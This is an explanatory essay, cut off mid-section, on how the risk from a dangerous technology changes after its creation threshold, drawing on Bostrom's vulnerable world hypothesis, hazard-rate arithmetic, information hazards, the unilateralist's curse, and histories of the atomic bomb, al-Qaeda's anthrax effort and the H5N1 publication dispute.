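# How the risk from a new technology changes after it is first created

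## What a creation threshold is, and what changes when it is crossed

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other loss from which humanity could never recover. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch about his book *The Precipice*, gives two examples of such a loss: a collapse that ruins the environment and leaves the survivors as foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that rules the whole world and never loses power. For most of history, existential risks were small and came only from nature. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate of less than one chance in 870,000 per year, based on the record of large natural disasters and on how long other mammal species last. Ord thinks the atomic bomb raised the risk humanity poses to itself above this natural level. He expects engineered pandemics and AI systems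 with the wrong goals to add to that risk over the next hundred years.

A technology's creation threshold is the point at which an actor (a person, group or state) can first make it. For the fission bomb, that point came in July 1945, when the United States set off the first nuclear explosive in the Trinity test. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, no government could have used one to destroy a city, however much it wanted to. After Trinity, the United States could, and within a month it had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

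Before a technology is created, nobody can use it. Once it exists, the size of the danger depends on several open questions: who else learns of the technology, how hard it is to copy, who would use it and what would stop them. The few atomic bombs of 1945, for example, could not have ended civilization. That became possible only after countries built large nuclear arsenals.

### Bostrom's urn

In the best-known metaphor for this situation, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to wise policy. Nobody knows how to put a ball back, meaning how to uninvent a technology.

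He illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real atomic weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that Szilard had discovered in 1933 that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the American government banned nuclear physics, the students it expelled would speculate about the reason, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would discover the method for themselves. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all glass and batteries, but they would miss some. Eventually extortionists, fanatics and people who wanted to see what would happen would destroy many more cities.

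The real history and the invented one include the same insight on the same walk, but they differ in how hard it is for anyone afterward to make the bomb.

Bostrom hypothesizes that the urn holds at least one black ball. More fully, he proposes that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors. The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, with many actors following their own interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom's remedies for the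 first two, far stronger preventive policing and global governance, are controversial. Whether a technology is a black ball therefore depends partly on the conditions in which it is invented. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He also sets the bar lower than existential catastrophe. "Devastation" in the paper means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. A technology could cause devastation on this scale and still leave humanity able to recover, so his argument does not apply unchanged to existential risk. He defines a stricter version of the hypothesis for existential risk, then sets it aside.

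### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types.

In a **Type-1 ("easy nukes")** vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would cause it even at great cost to themselves, will bring it about. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could release a biological agent that kills billions after a year of work, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

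In a **Type-2a ("safe first strike")** case, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have strong reasons to do so. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could be fairly sure of striking back after an attack, largely because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, in a world where missile launches are also hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then escape mostly unharmed, or believe it would, and mutual fear could push either side into war even if neither had unusual motives.

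In the **Type-2b ("worse global warming")** case, no single actor can do much damage, but a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, ordinary driving and farming might have led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the roughly three degrees actually forecast.

**Type-0 ("surprising strangelets").** The technology has a hidden flaw, and the people who first use it destroy civilization by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that converts ordinary matter into "strange" matter until the planet is gone. The chance of this is negligible according to analysis, though the analysis could be mistaken. He reserves the label for cases of bad luck, in which the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating, because they believed the benefits outweighed the downsides.

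### Risks that last and risks that the world runs once

In the type-0 case, unlike the other three, the danger comes from the first use and ends if that use goes well. Easy nukes, by contrast, would keep threatening cities for as long as people knew how to make them.

A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as having nuclear weapons. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving into a new condition. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but notes a few earlier mentions. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. If nobody deflects asteroids, a hit by 2030 is more likely than a hit by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. The size of a transition risk does not in general depend on how long the transition takes.

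Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the same distinction into equations. In their model of state risk, the yearly danger depends on the level of technology. In their model of transition risk, it also depends on how fast technology advances. The simplest version of the second model works like repeated rounds of Russian roulette. Doubling the speed of development doubles the danger in each year but halves the number of years, so the total danger stays the same.

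They read Bostrom's urn as a picture of transition risk, since the danger seems to come from drawing a ball. That reading fits type-0 vulnerabilities but fits the rest of his paper less well, because Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities as "opening and closing". In the easy-nukes story, the period of danger opens with the discovery and closes only when someone finds an affordable protection or civilization loses the ability to make the weapon. Until then, the world remains in a dangerous state.

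The atomic bomb brought both kinds of risk. In 1942 Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the Trinity test confirmed this. That was a transition risk, and it ended within moments of the explosion. The risk of nuclear war began at about the same time and continues today. AI may also bring both kinds of risk. The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk, but if the world survives the arrival of very capable systems, it could still face a risk each year that someone will misuse them.

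State risks and transition risks call for different handling. In his 2017 post *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Anders Sandberg used actuarial tools and concluded that people should reduce state risks as early as possible, since every year of delay adds to the total risk. Humanity might as well indefinitely put off any transition risk that doesn't reduce the state risks.

### Yearly risk and total risk

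The hazard rate, h, is the risk of catastrophe per year at a given time, given that the world has survived until then. Cumulative risk is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by a given date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also defines total existential risk as a probability that accumulates over time.

If the hazard rate is a constant 1% a year (a round number, not an estimate), the chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. The cumulative risk over the century is therefore about 63%. It is less than 100% because the catastrophe can happen only once, so the risk in year 80 applies only if the world has survived until then. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk is a little under 10% over a century and about 63% over a thousand years. *What is existential security*, a commentary on Ord's book, points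 out that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe practically certain eventually if the risk never falls.

When the hazard rate changes over time, one adds it up. On a graph of h against time, the sum is the area under the curve, and the chance of surviving to date *t* is

S(t) = e^(−area up to t).

With 1% a year for a century the area is 1, and e^(−1) is 0.37, as before. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the name "cumulative risk" to the area itself. Here it means the probability, 1 − S.)

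Suppose now that the hazard starts at 1% and halves every 35 years. The area under the whole curve is only about 0.5, and the total risk levels off near 40%, so permanent survival is more likely than not. But a falling hazard is not always enough. Suppose instead that it is 1% in year 10, 0.5% in year 20, 0.25% in year 40, and so on, halving each time the elapsed time doubles. If no catastrophe has happened yet, the chance of one during the next doubling is always roughly 7%. The doublings never end, so the catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the general condition that long-run survival is possible only if the area under the curve is finite. Sandberg also concluded that the hazard has to fall fast enough.

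This is why the creation threshold matters even when the yearly risk beyond it looks tiny. It also means that halting all further invention would not make us safe once a dangerous technology exists, because the yearly risk would stay at whatever level it had reached. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) contrast their approach with models in which stagnation is perfectly safe. They also note that development can bring technical solutions and the wealth to pay for them.

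### Where the yearly risk comes from

The hazard rate of a particular technology has parts, and different things move them. A rough way to write it is

h ≈ N × p × q × s.

| Factor | What it stands for | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| N, able actors | The number of people, groups or states that could make or obtain the technology and use it at full scale | Awareness and reproducibility raise it; controls on materials, equipment and access hold it down |
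| p, attempt rate | The yearly probability that one able actor sets off a potentially catastrophic use, on purpose or by accident | Counterterrorism lowers it |
| q, pass-through probability | The probability that nobody stops an attempt before it takes effect | Counterterrorism lowers it |
| s, severity probability | The probability that an attempt which nobody stops ends in existential catastrophe | Defences lower it |

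Awareness is how many people know that the technology is possible, roughly how to make it, and that it could do harm. Reproducibility is how little money, skill, time and material a later actor needs to make it again. An exploitation pathway is a particular way of turning an existing technology to catastrophic use, and finding a new one can raise any of the four factors. For example, a cheaper pathway brings in more actors, and one that the police do not know to look for raises q.

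N, the number of able actors, is zero before the creation threshold and at least one afterwards, so the whole product is zero until the threshold is crossed. In an example with invented numbers, if there are ten able actors, each has a 1% chance of making an attempt in a given year, half of the attempts get through, and one in ten of those ends in existential catastrophe, then the yearly risk is 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5%. Over a century, that comes to about 39%. Halving any one factor halves the yearly risk and lowers the risk over the century to about 22%.

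The formula helps keep the parts of the problem in order, but it is too simple for computing actual odds. It treats all capable actors as alike, though a state and a lone fanatic have little in common, and it treats their attempts as independent, though one may inspire another. It also works only while h is small. It suits type-1 vulnerabilities, where N is enormous and p is minute, and type-2a vulnerabilities, where N is a handful and p is worryingly high. Bostrom makes the same comparison without a formula, writing that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would be no great cause for alarm if only one in a million such actors would choose to. The formula doesn't suit type-2b vulnerabilities, which have no single attempt to count. A type-0 accident would come from the first use, so it has to be added separately as a one-time risk at the start. Even easy nukes fit imperfectly,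 since it would take hundreds of bombs, not one, to devastate civilization.

The pieces come from several works. The pairing of N with p draws on Torres (2016), *Agential Risks*, in which a dangerous tool does harm only when coupled with an agent who uses it "through error or terror", and on Bostrom's overlap between the people who have the power to destroy and the people who would want to. The hazard rate is a standard tool of survival statistics, which Sandberg and then Trammell and Aschenbrenner applied to existential risk. The closest earlier account of the whole sequence is Bostrom's story of Szilard and the glass, which runs from discovery through leaks, rediscovery and failed controls to use, but the story doesn't divide the sequence into factors that anyone could try to measure separately.

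## Awareness: how knowledge that the technology is possible spreads

Once one group has made a technology, outsiders can learn that it is possible, which approach works, or details such as blueprints and measurements. They can also realize that it could be used as a weapon, which isn't always obvious from a laboratory discovery. Each of these kinds of knowledge can spread without the others. After Hiroshima, newspaper readers knew that an atomic bomb was possible and what it did to a city, but hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project had the designs.

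*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper distinguishes data hazards, which come from detailed data such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb, for example, may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, because the developer can work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, since it shows everyone else that the effort isn't bound to fail. Knowing that a goal is achievable and knowing which route works are therefore both idea hazards, though knowing the route saves a later developer more work.

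A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy. Bostrom's examples are firms that imitate how a competitor organizes itself and people who take after a bad role model. A weapons program could also serve as a template if a rival government copied how it divided the work.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that are already public. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm to find the ones that would work best. Experts shorten that search when they discuss in public which ones worry them most. This is how knowledge that something would make a weapon usually spreads, and it is why Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that further discussion of a published idea is harmless.

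In the formula for yearly risk, new ideas, data and templates mostly raise N, the number of actors able to use the technology, while attention mostly raises p, the chance that an actor who already has the means will try to use it.

Bostrom also points out that a country's own research produces the information that later leaks to its rivals. Suppose a country has a large lead in weapons but can't keep secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation ahead of its rivals. If it invents new generations faster, it may not lengthen its lead at all, and both sides will reach more destructive weapons sooner.

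### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Just before the Second World War, physicists tried to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret. Szilard had been testing elements for a possible chain reaction. Physics Today (1976) recounts that he had not quite reached uranium when he heard in January 1939 that other scientists had discovered uranium fission. A chain reaction would be possible only if each nucleus that split released spare neutrons, which could split more nuclei. By March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi had both found such neutrons in separate experiments in New York.

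Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold the papers back. Fermi wanted to publish but, after a long discussion, accepted the majority's decision. Szilard had also written to Frédéric Joliot in February asking for restraint. Within a day or two of Fermi's agreement, the group learned that Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had published the same finding from Paris, in the March 18 issue of *Nature*. From then on, Fermi insisted that withholding the results made no sense. About a month later, the German physicist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to their War Office about the military potential of the new physics.

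The refusal in Paris was not unusual for the time. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976), even scientists who felt very responsible for the consequences of their work traditionally abhorred secrecy, because they thought interfering with open criticism would distort science as well as slow it.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi's group had measured how graphite interacts with neutrons, which helped show whether it could serve as a cheap material for reactors. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University, thought the group should not publish the result, and it didn't. In Germany, Walther Bothe's own measurement wrongly suggested that graphite would not work, and the Germans stopped experimenting with it. The American result would have given them a reason to check Bothe's, though nobody can know whether they would have corrected the mistake. By May, Louis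 Turner of Princeton was sending Szilard an unpublished paper and asking whether to withhold it.

Physicists failed to suppress the idea of a chain reaction, which several laboratories were about to reach anyway, but they did keep secret a measurement that a rival had got wrong. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Bostrom warns more generally that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

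### The unilateralist's curse

The New York physicists acted as one group because Fermi was willing to accept a vote, but nobody in Paris had taken part in it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. If any one of several groups can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgment, the group with the most favorable view of the step decides for all of them. Harmful steps will therefore be taken too often, even if every group wants only the common good.

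Suppose that 20 groups have made the same dangerous finding, that releasing it would do more harm than good, and that each group has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. Each group then has a 95% chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one releases the finding is therefore about 64%. In general, for *n* groups that each have a chance *r* of releasing it, the formula is

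1 − (1 − r)^n.

With five groups the result is about 23%, and with fifty it is about 92%.

Bostrom and his co-authors derive each group's chance of a mistake instead of assuming it. In their model, each group's estimate of a step's value equals the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. If the step's harm equals one standard deviation of the error, each group has about a 16% chance of thinking the step beneficial. With four groups, the chance of a wrongful release is then about one half.

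This calculation assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. Real laboratories read the same journals and talk to each other, so they will often make the same judgment. If all 20 groups always did, the chance of release would stay at 5%. If they agreed only partly, it would be between 5% and 64%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", by which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. Groups can follow it by sharing information and discussing the decision, although this may be impossible when the information itself is dangerous. Each group can also ask what would probably be true if every other group had decided against acting. In one version of their model, two groups should each act only if the apparent benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation of the error, and four groups only if it exceeds a full standard deviation. The groups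 could also vote, as Fermi's did. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference the next year at Asilomar, California, which produced broad agreement on guidelines.

The three philosophers raise a serious objection themselves, which is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, though most of his peers with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, bases its case mainly on this concession. Bostrom and his co-authors answer the objection by suggesting that successes may be easier to remember than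 failures, and that people in past centuries may have deferred to authority so much that some extra unilateral action did them good.

History is a weak guide to the most dangerous findings. It couldn't include a release that ended civilization, because nobody would be left to record it. Even if mavericks have a good record on average, there could still be a small chance of a mistake that outweighs all their successes.

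### Al-Qaeda and the warnings about biological weapons

A message found in Afghanistan is the best-known evidence that warnings can draw an enemy's attention to a weapon. In 2001 the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul. A US intelligence official confirmed to reporters that al-Qaeda had apparently used one of them (Taipei Times, 2002). The files included a message of April 15, 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* reproduces part of the message, in which al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention" to them, by worrying aloud again and again about how simple they were to make.

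He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US secretary of defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan as well.

Other evidence suggests that al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction began earlier. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced it to the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's work on such weapons to a longstanding ambition, which bin Laden called a religious duty. Al-Qaeda had set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, well before Cohen's broadcast. American warnings therefore can't explain why al-Qaeda wanted such weapons, though they may help explain why it turned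 to biological ones in 1999. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) makes the stronger claim that American concern prompted al-Qaeda to begin its program, but a few lines in which al-Zawahiri was recommending a project to a colleague are weak evidence for that.

Al-Qaeda's program started in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. The Pakistani microbiologist it recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when American-led forces entered Afghanistan in October 2001. If the warnings did cause this attempt, they made al-Qaeda want to make the weapon but did not enable it to do so.

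They may also have misled it. Al-Zawahiri had picked up the belief that such weapons were easy to make, but his own program's experience suggested otherwise. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but a false belief that a weapon is within reach can also start a program. Alex John London makes a related argument about AI in an essay published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction (NTI, 2024). He argues that governments that think AI could greatly speed up biological weapons programs may stop believing in efforts to prevent the weapons' spread, whether or not AI can do what people claim. He therefore wants researchers to test such claims rigorously before publicizing them.

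A promise not to use a weapon can draw attention to its value. Lewis and colleagues cite historical research on Japan, whose government took the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as a sign that Western powers thought them useful. Japan later developed biological weapons and used them in the Second World War.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that had infected only a few hundred people by 2011 and did not spread easily from person to person. That September, Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands, announced at a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that could spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different kind of experiment. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier publicly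 called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whether the journals should publish them. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, authorized researchers would still get the full details under this plan.

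The board mainly argued that publication could help someone misuse the virus, and that this risk outweighed the benefits for science and public health. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it worried less, at least at first, about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work. Supporters of publication replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. Each mutation in Fouchier's virus had already appeared in natural strains, though never all in the same one, so a similar virus might evolve naturally.

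The two sides also disagreed about how deadly the disease was. By January 2012, doctors had confirmed 577 human cases, and 340 of them, about 59%, were fatal. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the virologist Peter Palese thought this rate was too high because the count included only severe cases seen in hospitals. Michael Osterholm and Nicholas Kelley replied that blood surveys supported a rate between 30% and 80%. Even 30% would be far above the roughly 2.5% that Lewis and colleagues give for the 1918 flu, which killed at least 50 million people.

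In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board met again in March to consider revised versions of the papers. This time it voted for full publication of both, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Both papers appeared that year. The board had no legal power to stop them.

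By the time the board first voted, redaction could protect only the data. Fouchier had already announced at the conference that the goal was achievable, and the dispute made it clear that experts thought the result dangerous. The details could still help a less skilled group, which might know that something is possible and be unable to do it. But the board had much less left to protect than it would have had before the conference.

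US policy then moved toward deciding earlier. A 2013 framework required a special review before the Department of Health and Human Services could fund certain H5N1 experiments. One condition, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. If a virus is very unlikely to evolve naturally, research on how to counter it brings little benefit and may be the only way the virus could ever cause an outbreak.

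### When silence helps and when it does harm

Withholding a finding can keep it from people who could use it to develop defenses. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralize. They published without the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. This also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. It delayed correction of the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins, which tests contradicted once some of those laboratories obtained samples.

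A warning may also prevent an accident. In 2001 an Australian team looking for a way to control mice reported that it had made a mouse virus able to kill vaccinated animals. The virus is related to smallpox, and people feared that someone would do the same with smallpox. The Australian government leaned toward publication largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing the danger. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. Others thought the paper had created a danger and brought no benefit.

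Keeping a discovery secret also achieves less when other people are close to making it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized in 1939 that uranium might make an explosive and at first told nobody, but he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. After the bomb became public, outsiders worked out details for themselves. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012) describes how William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the fall of 1945 to learn and publish how the bomb worked. They extrapolated from an official report and had compiled a book by early 1946, which displeased the War Department.

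The value of a delay depends on its length. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a finding would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe. Withholding it would avoid a total risk of about 0.3% if others would publish it in three years anyway, and nearly 5% if they would take fifty years. Even a three-year delay can be worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare, but someone has to tell them what to prepare for.

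The risk of publishing a finding also depends on who the likely adversaries are. Lewis and colleagues argue that when the threat comes from a few sophisticated actors, such as governments with large weapons programs, researchers can share easily discovered findings widely. Those actors probably know the findings already or soon will, while defenders may learn something. When the threat comes from many unsophisticated actors, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it themselves. A finding is also more dangerous if it solves the hardest remaining part of a problem than if several equally hard parts remain. A paper that is harmless when published can become harmful later if the necessary equipment gets cheaper.

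By these standards, the case for openness is good for the botulinum toxin. Its worst plausible use would be as a terrorist weapon rather than a global catastrophe, and other laboratories could quickly check the claims. The case is weaker for the mouse virus, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization and the paper brought that possibility closer. H5N1 is harder to judge, because publishing the research may help someone who wants to misuse the virus, while withholding it may leave health officials less able to spot a natural version. Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the arguments over the H5N1 papers remained largely unresolved. They think uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, because underestimating it can do far more harm than overestimating it.

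Between full publication and silence, researchers can also screen who gets access to the details, or report a result without pointing out how someone might misuse it. Each option has drawbacks, and each works better before the result is widely known. A late public dispute over whether to suppress a paper draws attention to it, so Lewis and colleagues recommend assessing the hazard before the experiment begins, when there are no results to leak.

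## Reproduction: why later copies are easier, and what keeps them hard

A government that knows a rival has built an atomic bomb still needs money, skill, time and materials to build its own. Someone else's success reduces these needs, some far more than others.

### What a first success gives to followers

Followers know from the start that the effort can succeed, which American officials did not know about the fission bomb in 1941. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by the historian Michael Aaron Dennis, describes how Vannevar Bush, the director of American war research, set up three scientific committees to study whether such a bomb was practical. Bush asked President Roosevelt to approve a full-scale effort only after the third committee said it was.

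Doubts of this kind mattered much less after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union switched from modest research to an all-out program in 1945. Many people in France thought that only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952. China's test in 1964 suggested to poorer countries that they might not need to be highly industrialized either. These examples come from a chapter by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

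Followers can also skip much of the search for an approach that works. The Manhattan Project worked on two bomb materials, uranium and plutonium, and on two designs, because nobody could be sure which would work. By August 1945 a bomb of each kind had destroyed a city, so a later program could choose one and save the cost of the other. The Soviet program concentrated on plutonium and left uranium for later.

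Designs, materials and trained people may also move from one program to another. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Trained people often bring more knowledge than documents do. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, its particle accelerator, but physicists elsewhere often could not build one without help from one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimenter in Washington, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work.

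Eventually a supplier may sell the hard part ready-made. When biologists first used PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory depended on the one technician who could get it to work, but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Dennis describes this as skill becoming part of the hardware. Similarly, a government that wanted a bomb in the mid-1990s could easily buy computers as fast as those American weapons designers had used in the early 1970s.

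### What written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and from each other, and that written instructions do not convey. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it, and children learn to ride by practising rather than by reading a manual.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge. Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the task. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, because he thought building a bomb would be easy once the plutonium was ready. Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory included six theorists, twelve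 experimenters, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some purified plutonium, but many worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers told them that even the best computer models only approximate a real explosion. They therefore relied on judgment they had learned by working beside experienced colleagues and taking part in tests. According to Dennis, it takes an American laboratory roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about fifty such people.

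Many of the designers had a reason to stress judgment, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and their case was stronger if only tests could train their successors. But the minority who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to argue that their programs were enough.

Skill that exists only in people can die with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi think that nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented" if all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations. The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original trial and error. This qualifies Bostrom's point that nobody knows how to uninvent a technology, because the number of actors who could quickly make a technology can fall if nobody practices making it.

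The two sociologists say it would not fall to zero. Everyone would still know that nuclear weapons are possible, the nuclear power industry would keep some of the relevant skills alive, and a group content with a crude weapon might need much less skill than past programs did. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of a larger "unmaking", in which a country also dismantles the materials and institutions that support its weapons.

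### The Soviet bomb and the programs after it

Soviet bomb designers had about as much written help as anyone copying a technology could hope for. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test at Trinity. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet designers set out simply to copy it. They were among the best physicists in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority. Even so, the copy took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

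Those four years reflect more than the difficulty of the design. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country that the war had devastated, and its engineers had to develop skills they could not learn from Fuchs's papers. They learned from espionage which design worked and what its measurements were. Nobody can say exactly how much time that saved, because nobody knows how long they would have taken without it.

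Britain also tried to copy the Trinity bomb, and it had experienced people as well as papers, since several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon, so they changed the design to let crews finish assembling it in flight. They then ran into practical problems. Some castings shrank unevenly, for example, and production workers had to invent and practice techniques. Pakistan reportedly had a proven Chinese design and still took several years to master it. An American official remarked that having a design doesn't mean you can build the weapon on the first try.

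As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every later program took longer than the Manhattan Project. Later copies could still have been easier, because the United States was in a hurry and could spend enormous sums, with as many as 45,000 people building the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. A follower may use its advantages to save money instead of time. MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against using these dates to calculate how long it takes to design a bomb, because the programs differed in urgency and resources, and nearly all of them also had to produce their own bomb material.

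Hydrogen bombs spread differently. By the mid-1990s, four countries were known to have followed the United States from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs, and three of them had made the step faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters more for a country's first bomb than for its later, more powerful ones.

Iraq had plenty of money for its nuclear weapons program but still had no bomb by the Gulf War of 1991. The program began in the mid-1970s, collected the open scientific literature thoroughly and bought specialized equipment from companies in at least seven countries. An Israeli air raid in 1981 disabled its reactor and pushed it toward uranium, the harder route. A severe shortage of skilled people also held back both uranium production and weapon design. Dennis concludes from cases like this that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a program but probably won't stop it.

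### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts worried about which countries would build the bomb next, which they called the "Nth country problem". In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to test whether a country could design a bomb without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published what the US government has released about the experiment.

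The laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could read only open literature, but they could use the laboratory's computers for calculations and ask for unclassified technical help. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give anything away.

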